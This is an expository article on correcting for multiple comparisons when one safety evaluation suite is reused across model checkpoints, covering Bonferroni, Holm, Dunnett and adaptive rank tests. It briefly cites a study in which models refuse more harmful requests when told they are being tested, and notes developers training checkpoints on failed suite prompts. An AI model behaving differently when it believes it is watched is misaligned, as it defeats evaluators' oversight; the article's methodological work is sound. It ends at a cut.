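# Choosing a test statistic after seeing the data: validity compared with Bonferroni-type corrections when one evaluation suite is reused across model checkpoints

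## What is being tested when many checkpoints face the same evaluation suite

Developers of large AI models save copies of a model, called checkpoints or snapshots, as training proceeds. To learn whether the model is becoming less safe, an evaluator can run the same evaluation suite, a fixed set of prompts with fixed scoring rules, on every checkpoint and compare the scores. Language models answer the same prompt differently on different tries, so scores can differ by chance alone. A suite also yields many scores per checkpoint, and the evaluator must choose which of them to base the verdict on, often after seeing them all. Statisticians have two broad ways to handle this choice. The evaluator can pick the score by a rule that preserves the false-alarm rate, or pick any score and apply a stricter threshold. The best-known threshold rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error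 rate by the number of tests.

When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tests for capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, it evaluates several checkpoints and bases its final determination on the release candidates and on trends during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one language model released in June, describes this practice, and its *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, gives much the same account. Neither passage gives a statistical rule for weighing a trend. The published scores come from final checkpoints unless Anthropic notes otherwise, so outside readers mostly see results for only one of the checkpoints the company evaluated.

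### One baseline, twenty checkpoints, two menus

Suppose an evaluator accepts one checkpoint as the baseline and wants to know whether any of the 20 checkpoints saved after it is less safe. The suite has five categories of harmful request (say weapons, hacking, fraud, self-harm and hate speech) with 400 prompts in each. Every checkpoint, including the baseline, answers every prompt once, which makes 2,000 answers per checkpoint and 42,000 in all. The baseline gives harmful answers to 100 prompts (5%), 20 in each category.

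These numbers are realistic, if a little generous. When Anthropic put single-turn harmful requests to Mythos 5, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, 97.09% (± 0.20%) of the responses were harmless, so about 3% were not. Public safety suites tend to be smaller than the imaginary one. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that commonly used sets typically hold 100 to 500 harmful prompts.

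The evaluator can boil a checkpoint's 2,000 answers down to a verdict in many ways. Menu A lists the harmful-response rate in each category. Its five numbers come from five separate sets of prompts, so luck in the hacking answers has no bearing on the fraud answers. Menu B lists five ways of scoring the same 2,000 answers:

- the overall harmful-response rate;
- the mean severity, on a scale from 0 to 4;
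- the share of answers with the worst rating, 4;
- the share of requests the checkpoint complied with, whatever the content of the answer;
- the mean toxicity score from an automatic classifier.

The scores on Menu B tend to rise and fall together, since one very bad answer raises most of them, but they can still diverge. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small open models on harmless instruction data and then tested them on harmful requests. One Llama model complied with more and more of the requests as training went on, while the mean toxicity of its hate-speech answers changed much less. An evaluator who had chosen compliance as the test statistic would have seen a clear decline in safety, while one who had chosen toxicity might have seen little.

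### What a test promises

The null hypothesis is the claim under test, here that a given checkpoint is no less safe than the baseline. A test statistic is a number that the evaluator computes from the outputs, with high values counting against the null. The p-value is the probability, if the null is true, of a statistic at least as high as the observed one. The level is the highest false-alarm probability the evaluator will accept, here 5%. The evaluator flags a checkpoint if its p-value is at or below the level. All tests in the example are one-sided, so only a rise in harm counts as evidence against the null.

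Take the fraud category. A standard test divides the gap between the two harmful rates by the typical size of a gap due to chance:

z = (checkpoint rate − baseline rate) / √(2r(1 − r)/400), where r is the average of the two rates.

If the baseline gives 20 harmful answers and the checkpoint gives 32, z is 0.03/0.0174, or 1.72. The p-value is 0.043, so the evaluator raises an alarm. If the checkpoint gives 31, the p-value is 0.056 and there is no alarm. Across all 2,000 prompts, a smaller gap in rates is enough to raise an alarm, with 124 harmful answers (6.2%) from the checkpoint against 100 (5%) from the baseline.

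Whether the 5% guarantee holds depends on how the evaluator obtained the p-value. In the introductory text *Multiple Testing*, Hemerik (2026) calls a p-value valid if the probability that it is c or less is at most c, for every c between 0 and 1 and under every distribution the null allows. Each of the five p-values on Menu A can meet that condition even when their minimum does not. An evaluator who computes all five and reports the smallest as if it were the only one has a false-alarm probability above 5%.

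Failing to reject the null does not show that a checkpoint is safe. In that case, as Hemerik puts it, "we simply do not make a claim at all". This matters with rates this low, because if a checkpoint's true fraud rate had risen from 5% to 7%, the test above would miss the increase about two times in three.

Twenty checkpoints and the five statistics of Menu A make 100 tests, so the evaluator needs an error rate that covers more than one test. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in a stated set of tests. The false discovery rate is the share of alarms that are false, averaged over hypothetical repetitions of the screening run, with a run without alarms counting as zero. If a run raises eight alarms and two are false, the share for that run is a quarter. The two rates are equal when no checkpoint is worse than the baseline, because any alarm is then false.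 If some checkpoints are worse, the false discovery rate is the more lenient standard. The evaluator also has to state which tests make up the set, or family. A 5% guarantee for the five tests on each checkpoint is much weaker than a 5% guarantee for all 100 tests across the training run.

The strength of the evidence from one comparison depends on the set of comparisons it was chosen from. In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, without a system prompt, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54% (± 14%) of the time and the earlier Mythos Preview 70% (± 13%). Anthropic reports the drop as a regression, and its policy experts also judged the newer model slightly weaker overall in this area. If the margins are 95% intervals and the two sets of results are independent, a one-sided test gives a p-value of almost exactly 0.05. That is borderline evidence of a regression if someone planned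 this one comparison in advance, but the figures alone are weaker evidence if a reader picked it out of several pages of tables because it looked bad.

### Four things people call repeating the evaluation

Rerunning an identical test on stored outputs creates no new chance of error. The same answers give the same statistic and the same p-value, and a hundred reruns carry the single false-alarm chance of the first. (A test that uses random shuffling may wobble slightly from run to run. Fixing the random seed beforehand deals with that.)

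Each new way of scoring stored outputs adds an item to Menu B, and with it another chance of mistaking random variation for harm, even though no model runs and no new data comes in. Evaluators routinely change their scoring rules, and for good reasons. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, allows for this in its *Best Practice* (2026). Evaluators may refine the scoring rubric for open-ended answers in light of early outputs, and should document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. NAAIMES also calls for the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model and version, so an evaluator who revises a rubric halfway through the example has to rescore all 21 checkpoints. The guidance deals mainly with capability tests and doesn't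 cover refusal testing, tests of a model's propensities or the interpretation of results, so it doesn't quantify the statistical effect of a late revision. Documenting the changes doesn't lower the false-alarm rate, but it lets someone else count the choices, and any later correction will need that count.

Running the same prompts on a new checkpoint produces new outputs and adds a null hypothesis about that checkpoint. In the example, even an evaluator who uses only one statistic has 20 chances of a false alarm. These chances are not independent, because all 20 comparisons use the same stored baseline answers. If the baseline happened to give fewer harmful answers than its true rate implies, every later checkpoint looks worse than it is. When the baseline and each checkpoint have the same number of answers, half of the random variation in each comparison comes from the baseline, and any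 two comparisons have a correlation of about 0.5. Drawing new answers from an old checkpoint and testing again also adds a chance of error, and redrawing until the alarm goes away lets the evaluator choose the result.

So far, the checkpoints have not depended on the suite's results, and chance has entered only through the outputs. That changes when developers train a new checkpoint in response to the results. Suppose they see checkpoint 7 do badly on fraud and train checkpoint 8 to refuse the fraud prompts it failed on. Checkpoint 8 may do well on those 400 prompts but no better than checkpoint 7 on any other request for help with fraud. The main danger becomes that the suite will miss a real problem, and people disagree about whether developers should keep selecting the checkpoints that pass.

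### Are the prompts the whole target, or a sample?

"No less safe than the baseline" can mean no less safe on these 2,000 prompts, or no less safe on the kind of request they represent. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction for tests of correctness, between benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the set) and generalized accuracy (performance across the wider population of similar questions). The uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

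The difference comes down to which sources of luck the evaluator counts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score in two:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Prediction variance comes from the model giving different answers to the same prompt, and data variance comes from which prompts the suite happens to contain. If the evaluator cares only about these prompts, only prediction variance matters, and drawing more answers per prompt reduces it. If the prompts are a sample from a larger population, data variance matters too, and only adding prompts reduces it. Beyer and colleagues give an example of the second case, in which a deterministic model that fails on 75 of 150 prompts has a 95% interval of about 42% to 58% for its failure rate on new prompts from the same source. The same calculation for 20 harmful answers out of 400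 gives roughly 3% to 8%. They add that the real uncertainty is probably larger, since prompts from actual users may not resemble the benchmark.

The readings can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose the baseline always gives a harmful answer to the same 20 fraud prompts and never to the other 380, while the 20 later checkpoints, all alike, always fail on a different 32. The answers then involve no randomness. If the 400 prompts are the whole target, the later checkpoints are less safe and the alarm is correct. But if the prompts are a random draw from a vast pool of possible fraud requests, the baseline might fail on 5% of that pool and the later checkpoints on a different 5%. The true failure rates would then be equal and the alarm would be false. The gap of 12 would come from a draw with an unusually large share of the prompts on which the later checkpoints fail, and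 about one draw in thirty would produce a gap at least this large in this direction.

All 20 later checkpoints share that unlucky draw, so the evaluator sees 20 alarms, which together carry no more information about the wider pool than a single alarm does. Compared with 20 independent tests, this shared luck lowers the probability of at least one false alarm. But it also makes false alarms occur together, and the evaluator can easily mistake them for a trend.

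Wang points out that when checkpoints are scored on the same questions during training, the curve of their scores shows only prediction noise. Data noise, which comes from the luck of which questions were drawn, shifts the curve without making it more jagged. Wang considers the curve a usable guide when prediction noise dominates, as it usually did on the correctness benchmarks in the study. For different finished models on MATH500, a mathematics set, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. For two training runs from a common starting point, tested on 500 software tasks, it was about a sixth of that from prediction noise.

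Safety suites may not behave the same way. A model with heavy safety training may refuse most prompts every time and fail consistently on the same small group, in which case most of the noise would be data noise. An evaluator can check this by sampling several answers per prompt from the baseline.

When every checkpoint answers the same prompts, the evaluator can compare answers prompt by prompt (pairing), so that differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancel. For a set of 164 programming questions, Wang puts the gap needed for significance at 11 percentage points without pairing, 8 with it, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over repeated answers. Wang's rule of thumb is that the variance of the paired difference is close to that of a single model's score. By that rule, pairing would reduce the gap needed in the fraud category from 3 points (12 extra harmful answers) to about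 2 (8 extra). The rule comes from tests of correctness, however, and may not apply to harmful-response rates.

The wider reading matters for a release decision, because users will not confine themselves to the 400 fraud prompts in the suite. The narrow reading is defensible for a quick check between neighbouring checkpoints, and it detects smaller changes. The evaluator has to commit to one of them, because a p-value that is valid for the fixed prompts can be invalid for the pool they were drawn from.

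### Why "no difference at all" is a poor null hypothesis

The simplest null hypothesis is that a checkpoint and the baseline do not differ in any way, but this is nearly always false. Fraser and colleagues show how little it takes to move a safety score. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general instruction datasets with no safety-related questions, saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, and repeated every run with five random seeds. The experiments produced 150 checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark, and scored it by the share it fulfilled.

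Training on these datasets made the models substantially more harmful in every case, a real effect that an evaluator would want to catch. But scores also changed for reasons unrelated to safety. Five tests of the same checkpoint gave results different enough that a researcher's conclusion could depend on which run they used. For one model after four passes, the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the random seed. The two-proportion test gives that gap a p-value below 0.001, but the p-value is not valid because the two scores were chosen as the highest and lowest of five runs. Fraser and colleagues present this as their most extreme case, and the typical spread was smaller. Random sampling of the answers may also account for part of the gap.

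Other evidence suggests that seeds sometimes produce real differences and sometimes do not. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in training seed. If seeds made no difference, 5% of pairs should reach a p-value of 0.05. More pairs than that were significant on one question-answering benchmark, and fewer were on another. Successive checkpoints of a single run seem to vary in a similar way. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.9 across benchmarks between step-to-step noise and the noise from seeds or from the order of the training data.

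If small true differences exist between nearly all checkpoints, whether a test rejects "no difference at all" depends mostly on the number of prompts. Suppose an inconsequential training step raises the true harmful-response rate from 5% to 5.5%. With 2,000 answers from each checkpoint, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects the change about 18% of the time. With 40,000 answers from each, it detects the change about 94% of the time. Rejection is correct at either sample size, but it gives the evaluator little information about whether the change is a concern.

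The one-sided null, "no less safe", is better because a checkpoint that has become safer no longer counts against it. But any increase in the harmful-response rate still violates this null, so if jitter is as likely to go up as down, about half of all trivial changes violate it. An evaluator can allow for this by testing whether the rate exceeds the baseline's by more than a margin, say one percentage point, and can set that margin in advance from the spread between training seeds. By design, this test doesn't flag real declines in safety smaller than the margin. The fixed baseline also matters, because if each checkpoint only had to stay within a point of its predecessor, the rate could rise by up to 20 points over 20 checkpoints without any of them exceeding the margin.

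The margin also affects the choice of test. A permutation test reshuffles the outputs between the two checkpoints. Its guarantee is exact under the assumption that those outputs are interchangeable, which is the null hypothesis of no difference at all. The running example keeps the margin at zero, which simplifies the arithmetic but makes the alarms more sensitive than most evaluators would want.

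## How choosing among tests raises the false-alarm rate, and what Bonferroni-type corrections repair

Suppose the next checkpoint is exactly as safe as the baseline. An evaluator tests all five categories of Menu A at the 5% level and reports the one that looks worst. Each test has a 95% chance of raising no alarm. The categories share no prompts or answers, so these chances multiply, and all five tests come out clear with probability 0.95⁵, or 0.77. The evaluator therefore raises a false alarm about 23% of the time. For m independent tests at level α, the probability of at least one false alarm is

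1 − (1 − α)^m.

An evaluator who looks at a bar chart of the five harmful-response rates and tests only the tallest bar raises the false-alarm rate as much as one who computes all five p-values and picks the smallest. The baseline gave 20 harmful answers in every category, so the tallest bar always has the smallest p-value. The false-alarm rate is therefore still 23%, even though the evaluator runs only one test.

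Choosing among tests raises the false-alarm rate less on Menu B, because the five scores are correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, choosing among them would not raise the rate at all. If every pair had a correlation of 0.8 and the statistics were normal, the rate would be about 12%. So the number of tests sets an upper limit on the increase, and the correlation between them determines how close the increase comes to that limit.

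### Twenty checkpoints and one baseline

Suppose the evaluator fixes one statistic in advance and applies it to all 20 checkpoints, none of which is worse than the baseline. With new baseline answers for each comparison, the tests would be independent and the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In the running example, all 20 comparisons use the same baseline answers, which lowers the probability to about 34%.

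To see why, write the statistic for checkpoint i as

zᵢ = (B + Cᵢ)/√2,

where B is the luck in the baseline's answers and Cᵢ the luck in the checkpoint's own, all of them independent standard normal variables. B is the same in every comparison, hence the correlation of 0.5. A checkpoint triggers an alarm when zᵢ is above 1.645, which means when B + Cᵢ is above 2.33. If the baseline happens to land exactly on its true rate (B = 0), each checkpoint has only a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the baseline looks safer than it is by two standard errors (B = 2), each has a 37% chance, and the evaluator should expect seven false alarms among the 20. Averaging over all values of B gives the 34%.

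The expected number of false alarms is 20 × 0.05 = 1 in both designs, because expectations add whether or not the tests are independent. But a shared baseline concentrates the false alarms in fewer runs. Runs with at least one false alarm have 2.9 on average with a shared baseline, compared with 1.6 with separate baselines. Five or more false alarms occur in about one run in 15 with a shared baseline and about one in 400 with separate baselines.

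Testing all five categories on all 20 checkpoints makes 100 tests, and the expected number of false alarms is five whether the baselines are separate or shared. The chance of at least one false alarm is 99% with separate baselines and 87% with a shared baseline.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, found the same pattern in a simulation that compared every model with every other. Four simulated models of equal ability answered 400 shared questions, and the simulation tested all six pairs at the 5% level. Over 2,000 repetitions, at least one pair was significant 19.2% of the time, compared with the 26.5% expected from six independent tests. The six differences overlap because they come from only four sets of scores, much as the 20 comparisons with one baseline overlap. Mandujano Reyes warns against using the independence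 formula to check simulated error rates, and the gap between 64% and 34% above supports this warning.

### Bonferroni's correction

The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. This is the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality. It holds for any events at all, because adding up the probabilities can only count overlaps more than once. If each of m tests has a false-alarm probability of at most α/m, then

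P(at least one false alarm) ≤ m × α/m = α.

Under the Bonferroni correction, the evaluator compares every p-value with 0.05/m, which is 0.01 for the five categories on one checkpoint, 0.0025 for one category on 20 checkpoints, and 0.0005 for all 100 tests. In the simulation above, the correction lowered the error rate for the four models from 19.2% to 4.2%.

Under the union bound, the shares don't have to be equal as long as they add up to 5%, so an evaluator who worries most about weapons could test that category at 3% and the other four at 0.5% each. But the evaluator has to set the shares before seeing the results, because otherwise they could give the largest share to whichever category showed the strongest result.

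Bonferroni makes no assumption about how the tests depend on each other, but it does assume that each p-value is valid at the corrected threshold, not only at 5%. Normal approximations are usually least accurate that far into the tail. Permutation tests have a different problem: with B random reshuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). Chandrahas (2026) lists this limitation in *evalci*, which describes a software library for comparing model scores. With 999 reshuffles, no checkpoint could reach a threshold of 0.0005, however dangerous it was; reaching it requires at least 1,999 reshuffles.

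The stricter threshold also makes a test miss more real increases. Suppose a checkpoint's true rate of harmful fraud answers has doubled from 5% to 10%. A single planned test at the 5% level detects this about 85% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction, detection falls to about 45% for 20 tests and about 27% for 100. These losses are serious for a safety evaluator, so it matters how much of the strictness is necessary.

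### Thresholds that use more information

Šidák's correction replaces the union bound with the exact formula for independent tests. Setting 1 − (1 − c)^m equal to 5% and solving for the threshold gives c = 1 − 0.95^(1/m). For five tests this is 0.0102, barely above Bonferroni's 0.01. Hemerik explains that Šidák's threshold can be too lenient when the tests are dependent, roughly when they are negatively correlated. The threshold is safe in the running example because one-sided comparisons with a shared baseline are positively correlated.

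Dunnett's test, which statisticians use to compare several treatments with one control group, fits the example much better because it uses the correlation of 0.5 known from the design. With 20 checkpoints and a shared baseline, Bonferroni's real family-wise error rate is only about 3.3%, because the union bound counts overlapping false alarms more than once. Dunnett's test sets its threshold at the value that the largest of the 20 correlated statistics exceeds exactly 5% of the time. That value is 2.645, which corresponds to a p-value threshold of 0.0041 instead of Bonferroni's 0.0025. This raises the chance of detecting the doubled fraud rate from 45% to about 52% with no extra answers. The test relies on the statistics being close to normal and on the baseline and checkpoints having equally noisy scores. If the evaluator samples more answers from the baseline, the correlation falls and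 the threshold has to be recalculated.

The table gives each p-value threshold and, in parentheses, the number of harmful fraud answers out of 400 required to reach it. The baseline has 20 harmful answers, and 32 are required to reach the threshold for a single uncorrected test.

| Tests in the family | Bonferroni | Šidák | Dunnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 categories, one checkpoint | 0.0100 (37) | 0.0102 (37) | same as Šidák |
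| 1 category, 20 checkpoints | 0.0025 (42) | 0.00256 (42) | 0.0041 (40) |
| 5 categories, 20 checkpoints | 0.0005 (46) | 0.00051 (46) | 0.0007 (45) |

For the last entry, the evaluator applies Dunnett's calculation within each category and Šidák's across the five categories, which are independent of one another.

Hiltunen and Rho (2026), in *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments under Joint Normality and Exchangeability*, propose estimating the correlation from the test statistics themselves when it is unknown. They assume that the statistics are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and exchangeable, meaning that every pair has the same correlation. Under the null, strongly correlated statistics cluster around a common value, so a smaller spread indicates a higher correlation. The estimate is 1 minus the sample variance of the statistics, or zero if that is negative. A calculation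 like Dunnett's then gives the threshold.

In Hiltunen and Rho's two-sided simulations with 20 tests and a correlation of 0.5, the actual error rate was 3.5% for Bonferroni and 4.6% for the new method, against a target of 5%. With 1,000 tests, the rates were 1.9% for Bonferroni and 4.8% for the new method. The new method's advantage over Bonferroni grows with the number of tests and is largest when only a few of the effects are real. However, the proof applies only in the limit of very many tests, and Hiltunen and Rho suggest 20 as a rough minimum based on their simulations. With 20 tests, the estimate of the correlation is imprecise, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 when the true correlation is 0.5.

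The proposal adds little for the running example. When the evaluator compares 20 checkpoints with one baseline on one statistic, the design already determines the correlation. In Menu B the correlations are unknown, but there are only five scores, and nothing suggests that every pair is equally correlated. The full set of 100 tests isn't exchangeable either, since the correlation is 0.5 within a category and zero between categories.

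### Holm's procedure

Holm's procedure improves on Bonferroni without any new assumption. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Every test before that point counts as an alarm.

Suppose one checkpoint's p-values on the five categories are 0.004, 0.011, 0.019, 0.030 and 0.60. Bonferroni compares each with 0.01 and flags only the first. Holm flags the first (0.004 against 0.01) and the second (0.011 against 0.0125), then stops at the third because 0.019 exceeds 0.0167.

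Although the threshold loosens with each rejection, the chance of any false alarm stays at or below α. Suppose that α = 0.05 and that N of the m null hypotheses are true. By the union bound, there is at least a 95% chance that all N of their p-values are above α/N. In that case, as long as the procedure has not yet rejected a true null, at least N hypotheses remain, so the threshold is at most α/N. Every true null's p-value is above that threshold, so the procedure never rejects one.

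Hemerik shows that Holm rejects everything Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more, so plain Bonferroni has little advantage except being easier to explain. Holm helps most when many checkpoints are clearly worse, and its thresholds hardly change when only one or two are. It also remains about as conservative as Bonferroni when the tests are strongly correlated.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared these and other corrections on simulated evaluation data, with 3 to 20 systems and 15 to 1,000 test items. When the systems did not differ, Bonferroni and Holm both had a family-wise error rate of 2.3% on pass/fail scores and about 3% on numerical ones, well under the permitted 5%. The low rate on pass/fail scores is probably due partly to coarse p-values in small samples, since it rose from 0.2% with 15 items to 3.8% with 1,000. Holm detected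 about one percentage point more of the real effects than Bonferroni did (21.9% against 21.0% on pass/fail scores). Methods that calibrate the threshold for the smallest p-value by resampling the data had error rates closer to 5%.

Mandujano Reyes compared six openly available models of roughly 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark. Their accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly at the uncorrected 5% level, and three of those five remained significant under either the Bonferroni or the Holm correction. In a second, equally defensible analysis, one of the three had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes describes the two pairs that lost significance as indistinguishable from noise. That fairly describes the evidence, but the two differences may still be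 real, because nobody knows the true ranking of these six models. The simulation is better evidence that the correction controls false alarms, because there the truth was known.

An evaluator screening for safety can use a less strict Bonferroni correction than the author of a leaderboard, because the evaluator only needs to compare each new checkpoint with the baseline. For the 21 checkpoints in the running example, that takes 20 comparisons per statistic, whereas comparing every pair takes 210 and lowers the Bonferroni threshold to 0.00024.

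### Benjamini–Hochberg: a different promise

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead of the family-wise error rate. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the second smallest with 2α/m, and so on up to α for the largest. It then finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold and flags that one and every smaller one. For the five p-values above, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags four categories where Holm flagged two. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for certain kinds of positive dependence, including one-sided normal comparisons with a shared baseline.

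The procedure makes sense if an alarm only sends a checkpoint to a second, more careful evaluation, where a few false leads do little harm. It suits a release decision less well because, with a shared baseline, many runs can have no false alarms and an occasional run can have many, while the average remains acceptable.

### Which tests belong in the count

All of these thresholds depend on m, and the easiest mistake is to count only the tests in the final report. Chandrahas describes it as a common error to leave out comparisons that an evaluator ran but didn't report. The bar-chart example shows that m must also include every test the evaluator could have selected after seeing the results, even if nobody computed its p-value.

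When the same data are used both to shortlist tests and to run them, a Bonferroni correction must cover the full collection from which the shortlist came. Charbonnier, Verzelen and Villers (2013) make this point in *A Global Homogeneity Test for High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, where they test whether two groups of samples have different gene networks. There are far too many subsets of genes to test, so their procedure uses the data to choose a shortlist and computes test statistics only for that. In their example, the shortlist contains only the subset with the smallest p-value. Correcting for one test would then mean not correcting at all, although the procedure has in effect searched the whole collection.

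The same mistake is easy to make with a safety suite. If the evaluator looks at the five categories, picks the two worst and corrects for two tests, the threshold is 0.025 and the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.975⁵, about 12%. If the evaluator picks the eight most striking of the 100 comparisons and corrects for eight, the rate is about 47% with separate baselines. In both cases, a method section could truthfully report a Bonferroni correction. Correcting for two would have been right if the evaluator had chosen the two categories before the run, or on grounds unrelated to the results.

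In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) measured how quickly a monitor detects a change in the prompts reaching a safety classifier, using four classifiers, five kinds of change and 800 runs. The study highlights eight comparisons, seven of which survive Holm's procedure with adjusted p-values below 0.01. (An adjusted p-value is the lowest family-wise level at which the procedure would still reject.) Leong is unusually open that the eight were chosen after the results were available, stating that "the correction is over a post-hoc selected family". This disclosure doesn't make the correction sufficient, but it lets readers work out what a fuller one would involve. Four classifiers and five kinds of change make 20 combinations, and so at least 190 possible pairwise comparisons. At the 0.05 level, Bonferroni for 190 tests requires a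 p-value of 0.00026 or less, and an adjusted p-value below 0.01 in a family of eight doesn't show that a comparison would meet that threshold.

Correcting for more comparisons can also leave the verdict unchanged. Chandrahas reanalysed published scores of nine models on MMLU, an older knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions, to see which neighbours in the ranking really differed. The analysis applied Holm to all 36 pairs of models, not only the eight neighbouring pairs. Three of the eight neighbouring gaps were not significant, although they would have been without correction, with p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Correcting for only the eight would have led to the same verdict. The other gaps were clear enough to pass Holm's earlier thresholds in either case, so the same three p-values would have been compared with the same last three thresholds. With plain Bonferroni, the threshold would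 have been 0.0014 for 36 tests and 0.006 for eight.

Deciding which tests belong to the same family is partly a matter of judgement. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models, in six languages, refuse more harmful requests when told that they are being tested. It applied Holm separately to the 24 tests on harmful prompts and the 24 on benign ones. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% in each set but, by the union bound, only to 10% across the two. The split hardly matters for the main result, since refusals of harmful requests rose in all 24 combinations and significantly in 23. The choice of family matters more for an evaluator with only one flagged checkpoint out of 20.

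A sensible family includes every test that could lead to the same decision. If an alarm in any category at any checkpoint would stop a training run, the family in the running example has 100 members. An evaluator who corrects only for the five categories within each checkpoint keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5% per checkpoint, but with separate baselines would still stop a harmless run 63% of the time. Adding Menu B to Menu A doubles the count to 200 and halves the Bonferroni threshold to 0.00025, which remains valid even though the menus overlap. An alternative scoring rubric also adds to the count if the evaluator could have gone back to the old one after seeing the scores.

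A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, m, but sometimes m can't be counted. Suppose an evaluator reads through the answers, notices that checkpoint 12 seems oddly helpful with forged invoices, and then tests for exactly that. The evaluator has chosen this test from a set of possible tests that nobody listed, so m is unknown. Setting m = 1 because the evaluator ran only one test would be the same mistake as picking the largest of several results and counting only that one.

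## Choosing the statistic from information that is independent of the result

An evaluator does not need to count the possible tests if the information used to choose the test is independent of its result. One way to arrange this is to examine all the outputs without knowing which checkpoint produced which. The idea comes from the general statistical problem of comparing two groups of numbers. Many tests can do this, and which one works best depends on the shape of the data, which is rarely known in advance. In *A Conversation with Robert V. Hogg* (2007), Hogg, a statistician, recalls noticing, probably in 1963, that the combined data from both groups can guide the choice of test without raising the false-alarm rate.

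### The Hogg–Fisher–Randles test

Hogg, Fisher and Randles used this observation to build a two-group test in 1975. O'Gorman (2012), in *Adaptive Tests of Significance Using Permutations of Residuals with R and SAS*, calls it the first such test that was both practical and relatively powerful. Suppose an evaluator wants to compare 2,000 toxicity scores from the baseline with 2,000 from a new checkpoint. The test has five steps.

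1. Pool the 4,000 scores and sort them, ignoring which checkpoint each came from.
2. Measure skewness as Q₃ = (U₅ − M₅₀)/(M₅₀ − L₅), where U₅ is the mean of the highest 5% of scores, M₅₀ the mean of the middle half and L₅ the mean of the lowest 5%. Symmetric data give a value near 1, and a long upper tail gives a higher one.
3. Measure tail weight as Q₄ = (U₅ − L₅)/(U₅₀ − L₅₀), where U₅₀ and L₅₀ are the means of the upper and lower halves. Outliers raise this value.
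4. Use Q₃ and Q₄ to pick one of four rank tests.
5. Restore the labels, run the chosen test and raise an alarm if its p-value is 5% or less.

A rank test sorts the scores, assigns each one points based on its rank, and adds up the points in one group. The four tests differ in how they assign points. In the Wilcoxon test, a good general choice, a score's points equal its rank. The median test assigns one point to every score in the upper half, so an extreme outlier counts no more than a score just above the middle. The test for light-tailed data assigns points only to the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. The test for right-skewed data uses only the lower half, where the values lie close together and a small shift changes many ranks.

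O'Gorman gives examples with 20 observations in each group. If Q₃ is 1.1 and Q₄ is 7.8, the data are nearly symmetric with long tails, and the rule picks the median test. If Q₃ is 1.5 and Q₄ is 3.5, it picks the Wilcoxon test. *Hogg's Adaptive Test*, by Kloke and Kimes, documents an R version that reports which set of points it chose.

### Why the false-alarm rate stays at 5%

If the checkpoint does not differ from the baseline, all 4,000 scores come from one distribution. Whatever the sorted values are, every way of attaching 2,000 checkpoint labels to them is then equally likely. The positions of the checkpoint's scores are therefore independent of the values themselves. Q₃ and Q₄ depend only on the values, and each rank test depends only on the positions, so knowing which test the rule picked says nothing about whether that test will raise an alarm. If the rule picks the four tests with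 probabilities q₁ to q₄, which add up to 1, then

P(false alarm) = q₁ × 5% + q₂ × 5% + q₃ × 5% + q₄ × 5% = 5%.

The same sum explains why picking the worst-looking category fails. An evaluator who does that picks fraud mainly in runs where fraud happens to look bad. Among the runs where fraud is picked, its test has a false-alarm rate of 23%. Every other category has the same rate when it is picked, so the average is also 23%.

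Hogg's original argument used Basu's theorem. A statistic is sufficient if it contains all the information in the data about an unknown quantity, and complete if the only function of it that averages to zero for every value of that quantity is zero itself. Basu's theorem states that a complete sufficient statistic is independent of any statistic whose distribution does not depend on the unknown quantity. Here the unknown quantity is the common distribution of the scores. The sorted pooled values are complete and sufficient for it, and the rank statistics have the same null distribution whatever it is. Büning's chapter in *Statistical Inference, Econometric Analysis and Matrix Algebra* (edited by Schipp and Krämer, 2009) gives the proof for any number of tests and for more than two groups.

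The information can also be used to decide how much more data to collect, as in *A Two-Stage Rank Test Using Density Estimation* (Albers, 1995). Albers tests whether one set of numbers is centred on zero, so the hidden information is each number's sign, and the sorted absolute values determine the size of the second sample. Albers considers shifting the data first to remove a bias in one estimate, but rejects this because the sample size would then depend on the signs.

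### Yes/no scores and ties

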